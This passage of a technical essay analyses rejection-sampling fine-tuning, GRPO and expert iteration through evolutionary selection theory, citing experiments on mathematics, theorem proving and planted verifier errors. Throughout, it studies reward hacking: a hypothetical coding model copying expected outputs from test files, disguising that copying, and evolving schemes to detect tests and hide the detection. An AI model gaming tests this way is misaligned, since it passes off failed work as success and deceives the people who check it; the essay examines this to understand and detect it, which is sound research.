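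The content of the rejected answers does not appear in the formula. A solution with one wrong digit and a page of nonsense affect the step in the same way, because both are left out of the training examples. If the verifier accepted every answer, V would be 1 whatever the weights were, and its gradient would be zero. A model that trains on its own unfiltered answers therefore doesn't change on average in the first step, so the filter accounts for all of the expected change. The unfiltered model still drifts, because each sample is finite.

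The formula also connects the method to reinforcement learning. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a basic policy gradient method follows ∇V, the gradient of the pass rate. For any one prompt, ∇V and ∇log V point in the same direction and differ only by the factor 1/V. When the program trains on many prompts together, this factor determines how much each prompt counts. Davis and Recht show that in GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, the weight is close to 1/√(V(1 − V)) when it draws many samples.

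| Pass rate | Basic policy gradient | GRPO | Accepted answers, averaged per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 98% | 1 | 7.1 | 1.0 |

The weights in the last column apply only if the program averages the accepted answers to each prompt before combining prompts. Many developers would more naturally pool all the accepted answers. Each prompt then contributes about MV examples, each with an expected step of ∇V/V, for a total of M∇V. The first step on the pooled answers therefore follows the basic policy gradient, without the extra weight on hard prompts.

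Researchers disagree about how much the weights matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing by the number of accepted answers instead of the total number of answers, and reports better results than GRPO on every model and task tested. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these weightings to the plain pass rate. They point out that a flexible enough model, trained to the optimum, would pass every prompt under all of them.

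With further training on the same examples, the model approaches a different limit, which Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* as the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the right ones unchanged. If the base model used one correct method three times as often as another, the fully trained model would too.

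The odds between two correct answers can change before training converges. Suppose a model writes one correct answer 30 percent of the time, another correct answer 10 percent of the time and a wrong answer otherwise, and that training can adjust a separate number (a logit) for each answer's probability. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes the probabilities to about 51, 13 and 36 percent. Both correct answers become more likely, but the odds between them rise from 3:1 to about 4:1, because the more common answer appears more often among the examples, so training raises its logit more. Training to convergence would bring the correct answers to 75 and 25 percent, restoring the original odds. If developers stop early, the more common answer keeps an extra advantage that did not come from the verifier.

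### How close it comes to reinforcement learning

Xiong and colleagues tested whether a model needs to learn from its rejected answers. They trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen model and a three-billion-weight Llama model on about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampling new answers throughout training. The scores below are average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks. PPO is an older reinforcement-learning method that trains a second network to estimate rewards.

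| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT nearly matched PPO. RAFT++ also trains only on accepted answers, but it corrects for how much the model has changed since it wrote them and limits the size of that correction. RAFT++ came close to GRPO. Using the correction without the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

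Xiong and colleagues modified a basic policy gradient one feature at a time, using the Llama model, to find out what GRPO adds. Their version gave wrong answers a reward of −1. Dropping prompts whose answers were all wrong helped most. It helped little to drop prompts whose answers were all right, or to divide rewards by their standard deviation. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage comes from ignoring prompts with no right answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also ignores these prompts, which would explain why it does so well.

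One of the paper's own results fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt gives every answer to an all-wrong prompt a reward of zero, so this change should have helped too, but it did not. The ablation shows that a policy gradient with a reward of −1 can learn badly from such prompts, but it is less clear that GRPO works well because it ignores them.

Rejected answers may still be useful later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first hundred iterations, but its outputs also lost variety faster, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Xiong and colleagues think negative examples kept GRPO exploring. The theory does not clearly support this explanation. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that lowering an answer's probability tends to move probability from other unlikely answers to the most likely ones, and Kruszewski and colleagues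 attribute the loss of variety to reinforcement learning rather than filtering. Small samples could account for some of the loss in RAFT++. With four answers per prompt, a rare correct method is often missing from the examples, and training on the other methods then makes it rarer.

Chaudhry's experiment found a much larger gap. He wrote down his hypotheses, predictions and criteria for success before training any models. The task was to work out a whole number by following instructions, such as taking the integers from 3 to 51, keeping those divisible by 8, squaring them and reporting the median. Chaudhry trained a small set of added weights on a four-billion-weight Qwen model, using three sets of prompts:

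- 100 prompts that the base model usually solved (easy);
- 100 prompts of varying difficulty (mixed);
- the 73 mixed prompts that it had solved at least once, but not every time, in eight attempts (curated).

For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the base model wrote all its answers before training began, while GRPO sampled from the current model at each of its 300 steps. The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three runs, when the models always chose the most probable next piece of text. The base model scored 67.3 percent.

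| Training prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The preregistration covered only the curated comparison, in which GRPO drew 19,200 answers and rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew 14,016. Each method drew 19,200 answers in the easy and mixed comparisons, but Chaudhry added those comparisons after seeing the test results. For each set of prompts, he tried nine combinations of settings for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of rejection-sampling fine-tuning is unlikely to explain GRPO's lead. On a separate set of harder problems, GRPO's models reached the length limit so often that he drew no conclusion.

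He had predicted that rejection-sampling fine-tuning would gain most of GRPO's advantage if it used curated prompts, because GRPO learns nothing from prompts whose answers all pass or all fail. Instead, the model trained on curated prompts scored 2.7 points lower than the one trained on mixed prompts, although evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

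Part of the explanation may be how much weight each prompt received. Chaudhry pooled all the accepted answers, so easy prompts dominated. Hard prompts were 34 of the 100 in the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 examples (7 percent), while 85 percent of GRPO's gain from the same set came on hard test problems. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of examples per prompt might narrow the gap. Sampling only once probably mattered too, because a version with three rounds of sampling recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. This would also reconcile his results with those of Xiong and colleagues, who kept sampling new answers and had thousands of times as many problems. The study covers one artificial task and one base model, so it shows that GRPO beat this form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but not whether it would beat others.

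### What an accepted answer passes on

Training on an accepted answer changes weights that the model uses for every answer, and some later answers become more probable as a result. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula by Ren and Sutherland to measure such effects. In its simplest form, a small step of size η on answer y to prompt x changes the log-probability of answer y′ to prompt x′ by about

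η · ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′).

The product of the two gradients is positive if the same changes to the weights would make both answers more probable. This may well be true of answers that share a method or style, even when they answer different questions. The product can also be negative, and then accepting one answer makes the other less probable.

There is a good case for calling this heredity, because Godfrey-Smith's condition requires only resemblance, not copying. If the verifier had accepted different solutions, the coding model's next solutions would have resembled those instead. The two batches are similar partly because they come from nearly the same model, but the filter also contributes, since without it the expected first training step would be zero.

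The argument against counting this as reproduction is that nobody can identify a new answer's parents. Each of thousands of accepted answers contributes a little to its probability, and pretraining contributes far more. Engineers therefore can't use the Price equation to compare accepted answers with their offspring. The process also looks more like Godfrey-Smith's case of trial-and-error learning than like reproduction.

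These objections count against calling an accepted answer a parent, but a trait can be heritable in a population without anyone tracing its families. Breeders can measure heritability by dividing the change in the next generation by the difference between the selected parents and the whole population. In the coding company's example, 10 percent of all solutions gamed the tests, compared with 50 percent of accepted ones. If the trained model games the tests 34 percent of the time, 24 of the 40 points have been passed on, a heritability of 0.6. An engineer could check this figure by training a second copy of the model on the same number of unfiltered solutions. Sober's definition of adaptation does not mention individual parents, so heredity through shared weights is enough for an adaptation of the model.

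Such heredity can fail, because training does not always pass on a trait that selection favoured. In Chaudhry's first trial runs, the program rejected any answer that reached the length limit, so every accepted answer had finished in time. But the training left out the marker that ends an answer, and the share of validation answers that reached the limit rose to 36 percent. Once Chaudhry included the marker, the models reached the limit on only 1.7 to 3.3 percent of test problems, compared with 4.3 percent for the base model.

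Inheritance is easier to trace when training restarts from a fresh copy. Tencent's fresh copy received no weights from the reasoning model that wrote its examples, so anything it inherited from that model came through a million pieces of text.

### The five premises

Variation among the answers depends on the prompt. If every answer fails, the program has nothing to train on. If every answer passes, the filter removes nothing and the program trains on all of them, so the result of the first step is drift. Chaudhry's easy prompts came close to this second case, since the base model had solved each in at least six of eight attempts. Training on them did not raise accuracy.

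Differential retention is as strict as the verifier. Chance still affects which habits are retained from four samples on a single prompt, but its effects partly cancel out over thousands of prompts.

Heredity holds through the shared weights, to a degree that engineers can measure.

A single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not meet the condition of accumulation. Chaudhry's models trained for 1,664 to 6,920 steps, but all their examples came from the base model, and no step produced new answers for the verifier to check. The training also did not visibly extend what the model could do. With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 98 of 100 test problems, and the trained models solved 94 to 96. One round could make hard-coded outputs common, but it could not assemble an elaborate scheme for hiding those outputs if the base model never combined the scheme's parts.

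As in best-of-n sampling, we can test for selection for a trait by editing an accepted answer and scoring it again. The test matters more here because training raises the probability of everything in an accepted answer, including parts that had no effect on the verdict. After Chaudhry's training, for example, 82 to 85 percent of the models' sampled answers stated the result explicitly, up from 77 percent. His verifier did not require this, because it took the last whole number in the text when an answer had no explicit statement. Stating the result may have helped answers pass by keeping the verifier from picking up the wrong number, or it may have been more common in correct solutions. Deleting the statement from accepted answers and checking them again would show how often they needed it to pass.

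## How expert iteration repeats search, selection and training

One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on answers that the base model wrote. Expert iteration repeats the process, using each improved model to search for the next round's answers. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, applying it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones.

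### The cycle in board games

The method uses a fast player, the apprentice, and a slow one, the expert. The apprentice is a neural network that chooses a move without looking ahead. The expert is a search program that tries out possible continuations and uses the apprentice's policy to decide which to try first. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program saves positions from them.
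2. The expert searches from each position, and the program records which moves it prefers.
3. Gradient descent trains a new apprentice to predict these preferences.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert in the next round.

The expert simulates 10,000 continuations from a position and gradually shifts them towards the moves that win most often. A move that the apprentice plays with probability π also gets a bonus of 100π/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the search has tried it. At π = 0.5, the bonus starts at 50 and falls to 0.05 after 999 tries, so the simulation results can outweigh the apprentice's initial prediction.

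In a test of this guidance, search with a trained network beat search without one in 97 percent of games. Search without a network but with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent. Later apprentices, which did not search, also comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. This is good evidence of accumulation, because an apprentice that only imitates an expert should at best play about as well as that expert. The final expert won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had been winning the Hex olympiads, when both used 10,000 iterations per move.

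DeepMind independently developed the same cycle for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and used about 100,000 times as much computation in training. A new version replaced the current one only if it won a match between them, so the process selected among whole models as well as among moves. Its successor, AlphaZero, applied the cycle to chess and shogi too, but without these matches.

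### From games to proofs

The early versions for language models, STaR (2022) and ReST-EM (2023), replaced the tree search with ordinary sampling. The model wrote answers to a set of problems, the program kept the correct ones and trained the model on them, and the next round sampled from the trained model. STaR also got examples from problems the model had failed, by showing it the correct answer and asking for reasoning that led to it.

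Theorem proving is closer to the board games, because a proof assistant such as Lean can check each step of a formal proof. Polu and colleagues were the first to apply expert iteration to theorem proving. *Prover Agent* (2025), which describes a later system, reports that they solved more problems by alternating search with training than by search alone, using the same amount of computation. Their model also moved from easier statements to harder ones without anyone sorting them by difficulty.

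### Repetition without accumulation

Repeating a filter does not by itself produce accumulation. Suppose a model has a fixed set of possible answers to a prompt and trains to convergence on those the filter accepts. It then stops writing wrong answers, as in the earlier example where two correct answers ended at 75 and 25 percent. In the second round every answer passes, so the filter removes nothing and the probabilities stay the same.

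With graded scores, further rounds do change the model, but a single larger round would have the same effect. The best of n answers has a rank below u, among the original model's answers, with probability uⁿ. If the model learns to imitate these winners exactly, the probability for the best of n answers in the next round is (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u^(n²). Two rounds of best-of-8 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-64. This is like Neander's cylinder, where the last mesh alone would have sorted the beads.

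Training usually stops before the model imitates the selected answers exactly, so a second round can raise the pass rate just by completing the imitation that the first round started. A pass rate that rises from round to round is therefore weak evidence of accumulation. A better test is whether later rounds find answers that the original model could not have produced in any practical number of samples.

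### How new answers come within reach

Through generalisation, training on some prompts can improve the model's answers to others. A program that draws eight samples per prompt may then find answers that it could not reach before.

| Pass rate of one sample | Chance of at least one accepted answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |

The first round trains mostly on answers to the easier prompts. If this raises the pass rate on the hardest prompts from 0.01 to 0.05, the chance that each of them supplies an example in the second round rises from 0.08 to 0.34. The original model could have reached 0.34 with 41 samples per prompt, so in this example generalisation from easier to harder prompts only saves computation. It would matter more if the original pass rate were one in a billion, because the original model would then need hundreds of millions of samples per prompt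 to reach the same chance.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports this kind of generalisation on puzzles about working out who is lying. The training puzzles had two or three characters. After one round with a correct verifier, a four-billion-weight model's accuracy on puzzles with six to eight characters rose from 10.3 to 21.4 percent. The training compared preferred and rejected answers rather than imitating accepted ones, but expert iteration also needs training on easy problems to help with hard ones.

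Earlier rounds can also make parts of a complex trait common before the whole trait is selected. Suppose the coding model copies expected outputs from the test file in 1 percent of its solutions, and disguises the copying in 1 percent of those. With eight samples on each of a thousand prompts, the company can expect 0.8 solutions that do both. If copying passes the tests and rises to 50 percent after a round or two, the company can expect 40, even if the model is no more inclined to disguise what it copies. If the company then added a check that rejects undisguised copying, there would be plenty of disguised solutions left to select. This requires undisguised copying to pass at first. If only disguised copying passed, undisguised copying would not be selected and so would not become common.

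Tree search can combine parts within a single round. If a proof has ten steps and the model proposes the right next step 20 percent of the time, it would take about ten million attempts on average to write the whole proof correctly in one go. If the program could recognise and keep each correct step, it would take only fifty proposals on average, for the same reason that Arthur's lock opens quickly when correct letters stay in place.

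Lean is less helpful than this, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads to a proof. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that a sum is never negative. Splitting the sum in two is valid and makes one part easy to prove, but the other part can be negative, so the proof cannot succeed. A search program may spend much of its budget on such dead ends.

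### Rounds and results in theorem proving

*Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a theorem prover that went through eight rounds. In the first, an existing prover wrote 16 proofs for each formal statement in a set that eventually grew to 1.78 million statements. Lean checked the proofs, and one correct proof per statement, chosen at random, was kept for training. Each later round sampled from the latest prover, added the new proofs to those already kept, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on all of them. The provers eventually solved 29,700 problems in Lean Workbook, a public collection, compared with 15,700 for earlier systems.

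The table gives the share of problems solved on miniF2F, a set of mostly school and competition problems. It compares the prover that generated the first round's proofs with the prover that resulted from all eight rounds.

| Attempts per problem | First prover | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50.0% | 57.6% |
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| 25,600 | 58.5% | 64.7% |

The gap between the first prover and the later one barely narrowed as the number of attempts grew. If the rounds had only made the first prover's rare proofs more common, it should have caught up. This suggests the later prover found proofs that the first was unlikely to find in any practical number of attempts. But the problem set also grew between rounds, so some of the gain may have come from new problems rather than from building on earlier proofs.

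*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, which is closer to the original method because it searches for proofs step by step. Each round runs about ten million tree searches on about three million problems. The system solved 95.08 percent of the miniF2F test problems, though this result also depended on a second model that divided hard theorems into smaller goals.

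Li and colleagues adapted the seven-billion-weight version of this prover to the mathematics of optimisation. Two rounds of expert iteration raised the share of test problems solved from 13.25 to 28.75 percent with the smaller search budget, and from 32 to 50 percent with the larger one. The gains shrank with each round. Li and colleagues suggest that the remaining problems need longer proofs, which leave little room for error.

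### When further rounds stop helping

Diminishing returns alone do not show whether a method is adding new abilities or using up old ones. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tried to distinguish the two with small programming tasks. A four-billion-weight model saw two examples of how a piece of text should change and had to write a program that also worked on hidden examples. Strozzi ran two rounds in the style of STaR and repeated the experiment four times. With eight attempts per task, the share of tasks solved rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On harder tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points.

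The advantage reversed when the models had more attempts. In the run that Strozzi reports in most detail, the trained model solved 53 percent of the easier tasks with eight attempts, against 46 percent for the starting model. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 61.5 percent and the starting model 68 percent. The starting model was ahead at 64 attempts in all four runs, on both sets of tasks. Training in this experiment therefore made some rare solutions common and others too rare to find. Two rounds on one small model cannot rule out accumulation in a longer run, and Strozzi mentions a study in which a model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning solved problems that its base model never solved.

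Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, also ran two rounds, on a voice agent that can reason and look things up while the user is still talking. In each round, they sampled four attempts at every training scenario and kept those that were correct and met rules about speech and tool use. Both columns below give the percentage of exactly correct answers on the same 200 tasks. The question arrived in pieces at speaking speed in the first column and all at once in the second. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

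| Model | Question in pieces | Complete question |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rounds | 69.5 (63–76) | 51.5 (44–58) |
| Round 1, stopped early | 68.5 (62–75) | 71.0 (64–77) |
| Round 1, final | 72.0 (66–78) | 63.5 (57–70) |
| Round 2, stopped early | 74.5 (68–80) | 68.5 (62–75) |
| Round 2, final | 70.0 (64–76) | 68.5 (62–75) |

The first round clearly helped with complete questions. There is no clear evidence that the second helped with either complete questions or questions that arrived in pieces, because all its intervals overlap with those of the first. On a larger set of 448 tasks, the round 1 model scored slightly higher than the round 2 model when questions arrived in pieces, 70.3 to 68.3 percent. Li and Shi also changed the filter between rounds and combined the accepted answers from both, so the effect of repetition can't be separated from the effects of these changes.

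In further experiments, Li and Shi found that losses can accumulate too. On questions that required several searches, the agent at first typically made five tool calls and answered 68 percent correctly. The filter favoured brief answers, and over successive rounds the agent's calls fell to one or two and its accuracy to 40 percent. Once thorough searches had become rare, the agent produced few examples it could relearn them from. Li and Shi raised accuracy to 60 percent by adding examples from the earlier model, which still searched thoroughly.

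### Loss of diversity

The model would lose some variety even if the filter treated all correct answers equally. Suppose it imitates exactly N accepted answers to a prompt in each round and learns nothing relevant from other prompts. The probability that two of its answers use different methods is then multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N each round. With N = 4, about a tenth of the original variety remains after eight rounds. This random loss is called drift, and it follows the same formula for gene variants in a small population that reproduces by cloning. Drift should be much slower in practice, because thousands of prompts share the same weights and many of them call for the same methods.

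Experiments disagree about whether variety falls. In Strozzi's runs, the average number of different correct programs collected per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, even though the trained model solved fewer tasks with 64 attempts. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) found that rejection-sampling fine-tuning made answers to school word problems more varied, while GRPO made them less varied, in all three repetitions. This difference did not show up in the shares of problems solved within 8 or 32 attempts. The number of problems a model can solve can fall while the variety of its answers rises, or the reverse. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trained models to shorten proofs, expert iteration gave better results than reinforcement learning when a model had 32 attempts, but worse results when it had one. Filtering therefore need not reduce variety as much as reinforcement learning does.

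Xin and colleagues found that over longer runs their prover settled into a style of proof and stopped improving. They responded with a "soft reset". The current prover solves all the old problems again and often finds shorter proofs. They then discard most of the steps in these proofs and train a fresh model on the rest. The new model does worse at first, but after further rounds it overtakes the old one. Xin and colleagues attribute this to the new model exploring more, though cleaner training data could also explain it.

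### Directed variation

Biologists call mutation random because a mutation is not more likely to occur when it would be useful. In expert iteration, however, the search steers towards promising answers before the final filter is applied. Directed variation of this kind does not stop a trait from being an adaptation on Godfrey-Smith's account. But it can change how much of the trait is explained by selection.

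Suppose 10 percent of the coding model's unaided solutions game the tests, compared with 60 percent of the solutions a search submits and 65 percent of those the verifier accepts. The verifier's selection adds five percentage points. Whether the fifty points added by the search also came from selection depends on how the search worked. If it ran the tests on unfinished solutions and continued the most successful ones, it was selecting among partial solutions. If it showed the model the expected outputs, much as STaR shows a model correct answers, gaming may have become common before any selection took place.

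Tree search shifts its effort towards moves that do well in simulation, so much of what looks like directed variation from outside is selection within the search. The rest comes from the policy, which earlier rounds of selection have shaped. A test for adaptation therefore needs records of the discarded branches as well as the finished answers. Such records can be kept, since Li and colleagues trained their prover to prefer successful steps over failed alternatives from the same point in a proof.

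### The five premises

Variation among the candidates depends on the search method. The Hex program tries every legal move at least once from the position it is considering, whereas sampling from a language model may never produce an unlikely answer.

Differential retention can depend on more than correctness. Xin and colleagues discard proof steps to which the model assigned very high or very low probability, so an improbable step can complete a proof and still have no influence on the next model.

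A model often inherits traits from its predecessor only through the training data. Anthony and colleagues reset the apprentice's weights in every round, and Lin and colleagues returned to the same base model. A trait then reaches the next model only if it shows in the recorded moves or proofs, or if the base model already had it.

Expert iteration can meet the accumulation condition, unlike a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but each run has to be checked. The trained model must write the next round's answers, and some of these must build on what earlier rounds made common. The Hex results meet this standard well. Lin and colleagues' results probably do, while Strozzi's look more like repeated filtering without this build-up. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a prover that learns to repair its own proofs. Its changing errors are another sign of new variation, because some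 appear only after earlier repairs. A direct test would compare several rounds with one large round that used the same problems and the same total computation. Polu's comparison with search alone comes close to this.

Through accumulation, the coding model can develop an elaborate scheme for detecting tests and hiding the detection, but only if the intermediate versions also pass the filter or become common for some other reason. An engineer who finds such a scheme after twenty rounds should therefore look for its simpler forerunners among the accepted solutions of earlier rounds.

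Selection for the trait itself is harder to show when answers are long. Xin and colleagues give the same reward to every step in a finished proof, so pointless steps can spread along with useful ones. Solving the old problems again removes some of the pointless steps, because the stronger prover often finds a proof without them.

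## Traits that spread although the filter never scored them

In expert iteration, a pointless proof step can spread because it is in the same proof as useful steps. A trait can also spread without appearing in any accepted answer. Such cases are easier to recognise if we know what the filter would do by itself.

### The exact filter

Suppose 8 percent of the coding model's answers to a prompt are sound, 2 percent are hacks that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects the other 90 percent. If training reproduced the accepted answers in exact proportion, 80 percent of the trained model's answers would be sound and 20 percent would be hacks. Both kinds would be ten times as common as before, and there would still be four sound answers for every hack.

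Selection favoured the hacks over rejected answers, but not over other accepted answers. Relative fitness, w, is 10 for every accepted answer and 0 for every rejected one. The covariance of w with hacking is therefore 10 × 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.18, which is the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.20. Among the accepted answers alone, w is constant, so the covariance is zero. Selection explains why the model now hacks where it used to fail, but not why it hacks on a fifth of its attempts instead of solving the problem, because the ratio of hacks to sound answers came from the base model.

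Reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty also preserves this ratio if training reaches its optimum. The optimal policy is proportional to π(y)exp(r(y)/β), as in the limit of soft best-of-n sampling. Here r is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Hacks and sound answers are both accepted, so they get the same factor. With β = 0.5, that factor is about 7.4, and the shares become 36 percent sound answers, 9 percent hacks and 55 percent rejected answers.

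The ratio of hacks to sound answers is fixed for each prompt, but it can change across a set of prompts. Suppose an easy prompt gets 80 percent sound answers and no hacks, a hard prompt gets 5 percent sound answers and 5 percent hacks, and both are sampled equally often. Hacks are initially 5 of every 90 accepted answers, or about 6 percent. After exact filtering, every answer passes, and hacks make up half of the answers to the hard prompt and a quarter of the total. Their overall share more than quadruples only because the hard prompt now produces as many accepted answers as the easy one. An engineer should therefore compare hacks with sound answers on each prompt before concluding that training favoured the hacks.

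This comparison requires knowing which accepted answers are hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with rewards from a verifier, reports that rising rewards can hide a growing share of hacks. It argues that even a complete training record cannot show which accepted answers are hacks if the verifier's verdicts are the only evidence of correctness, because different assumptions about which ones are correct fit the record equally well.

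### Multiplication with planted errors

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, used the exact filter as a baseline and measured how far training departs from it. Their model had only 101,706 weights and one task, multiplying two numbers from 2 to 9. There are 64 such prompts and 100 possible answers, from "00" to "99", so they could calculate the probability of every answer at every training step instead of estimating it from samples.

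On each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The experiment varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. At one extreme, every prompt had a different wrong answer, so the verifier might accept 17 for 6 × 7 and 91 for 6 × 8. At the other, all 64 prompts shared one, such as 17. The verifier made the same number of errors in both cases.

The base model had learned from examples that included a few of these wrong answers. Its hack fraction (the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts) was 0.128. An exact filter would not have changed this fraction. The table gives averages over ten reinforcement learning runs.

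| Model | Hack fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.128 | 0.441 |
| Trained, a different wrong answer on each prompt | 0.025 | 0.974 |
| Trained, the same wrong answer on all prompts | 0.160 | 0.840 |

If the difference arises because all prompts share the same weights, it should vanish when each prompt has its own weights. Li, Pandey and Chen therefore trained 64 copies of the base network, each on a single prompt. The change in the hack fraction then hardly depended on how many prompts had the same wrong answer. It rose by 0.002 with each doubling of that number, compared with 0.021 for the shared network. When every prompt had the same wrong answer, the separate copies ended with a hack fraction 0.090 below the base model's and an accuracy of 0.959.

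### How a verdict on one prompt affects another

A formula from earlier work explains how the prompts influence one another. If training follows the gradient of the average pass rate in very small steps, the log-probability of answer y to prompt x changes at the rate

(1/N) Σ Cov[r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′))].

The sum runs over all N prompts x′, and each covariance is over the answers y′ that the model might give to x′. The reward r is 1 or 0. K is the product of gradients ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′), which was used to measure heredity in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. If every prompt has its own weights, K is zero between different prompts, so only the term for x itself remains.

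To apply this to a wrong answer h, assume that K is 1 between h on one prompt and h on another, and 0 for all other pairs. The covariance for prompt x′ is then

π(h | x′) · (r − V),

where r is the reward for h on that prompt and V is the pass rate. Each prompt on which the verifier accepts h pushes it up everywhere, and each prompt on which the verifier rejects it pushes it down everywhere.

For example, suppose the model gives h with 5 percent probability on each of ten prompts, and the pass rate is 50 percent. If the verifier accepts h on three of them, the pushes add up to 3 × 0.025 − 7 × 0.025 = −0.10, so h becomes less common. If it accepts h on eight, the total is +0.15 and h becomes more common. But if the pass rate later reaches 90 percent while h is still at 5 percent, the total for eight prompts is 8 × 0.005 − 2 × 0.045 = −0.05. The same wrong answer can therefore spread early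 in training and decline later. In this simplified case, h rises when the share of its probability on accepting prompts exceeds the pass rate. It gains on the correct answer only if it also rises faster.

The argument should also apply to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, although Li, Pandey and Chen did not test it. When a program pools all the accepted answers, its expected first step follows the same gradient of the pass rate. The program never explicitly penalises a rejected answer, but making the accepted answers to a prompt more probable leaves less probability for the others.

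### How firm the result is

At the learning rate used for the main results, training reliably suppressed separate wrong answers, doing so in all ten runs. The increase for a shared wrong answer is not reliable. Five of the ten runs ended with a hack fraction of 0.08 or less, four ended between 0.14 and 0.22, and one reached 0.56. The median of 0.11 is below the base model's value, and the mean would also be 0.11 without the highest run.

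The learning rate also affects the hack fraction. Li, Pandey and Chen reported the smallest rate, usually 0.001, that brought the verifier's reward close to its best value. The next table shows how the average hack fraction changed from the base model at other rates.

| Learning rate | Different wrong answers | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
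| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

At every rate, hacking ended higher when the prompts shared a wrong answer than when each had a separate one. Whether it ended above or below the base model's level depended on the rate. At 0.003, the shared wrong answer spread in all ten runs. At 0.01, even the separate wrong answers spread, and accuracy in those runs fell to 0.275. A version of GRPO gave the same ordering at all three rates tested.

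How often the base model gives a wrong answer to each prompt also matters, because the formula weights prompts by that frequency. In the main experiment, the base models had learned each wrong answer mostly on the prompts where the verifier would later accept it. Li, Pandey and Chen also tried base models that gave one wrong answer about equally often on every prompt. With these models, shared weights made that answer less common than separate parameters for each prompt did, even when the verifier accepted it on half of the prompts.

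The number of errors a verifier makes is a poor guide to how those errors will affect training. In one test, the verifier accepted two wrong answers on each prompt, one common to all prompts and one specific to that prompt. Correcting it to reject the common answer eliminated 64 errors, as did correcting it to reject all the specific ones. Accuracy after training was 0.987 with the common answer removed and 0.909 with the specific ones removed. At three times the learning rate, the gap was 38 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 22 to 55.

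These results all come from one tiny network with errors that the experimenters planted. The simplified account, in which prompts affect one another only through identical wrong answers, is also incomplete. With measured values of K, it correctly predicted the direction of other prompts' exact effect on a prompt 70 percent of the time, and the effects it leaves out were about as large as those it includes.

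Two hacks by a language model can share a method without sharing any text. Copying expected outputs from the test file produces a different program for each problem, but if the method works on most problems, it may behave like the wrong answer that all prompts share. A faulty algorithm that passes one weak test is more like a wrong answer specific to one prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this difference could reconcile two results from 2026. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang found no growth in accepted wrong programs on individual tasks, and the leaks there were specific to each task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues found that reinforcement learning amplified a hack that edits the test file and so works on every task. Nobody has yet measured K or the relevant probabilities in either setting.

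### Lande's equation

Biologists have long had an equation for traits that change because selection acts on other traits. The evolutionary geneticist Russell Lande wrote it as

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here z̄ is a list of the average values of several traits, and Δz̄ is the change in those averages over one generation. *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* (Watanabe, 2023) describes the other two terms. The selection gradient β gives, for each trait, the slope of relative fitness against that trait in a regression that includes the other traits. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. Its diagonal entries measure how much heritable variation each trait has, and its other entries measure how much each pair of traits varies together genetically.

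For two traits, the equation reads

Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
Δz̄₂ = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂.

Let both variances be 1 and the covariance 0.5. If β₁ is 0.4 and β₂ is 0, the first trait rises by 0.4. The second rises by 0.2, a correlated response, although it has no effect on fitness. If β₂ is −0.1 instead, the second trait still rises, by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, even though selection acts against it.

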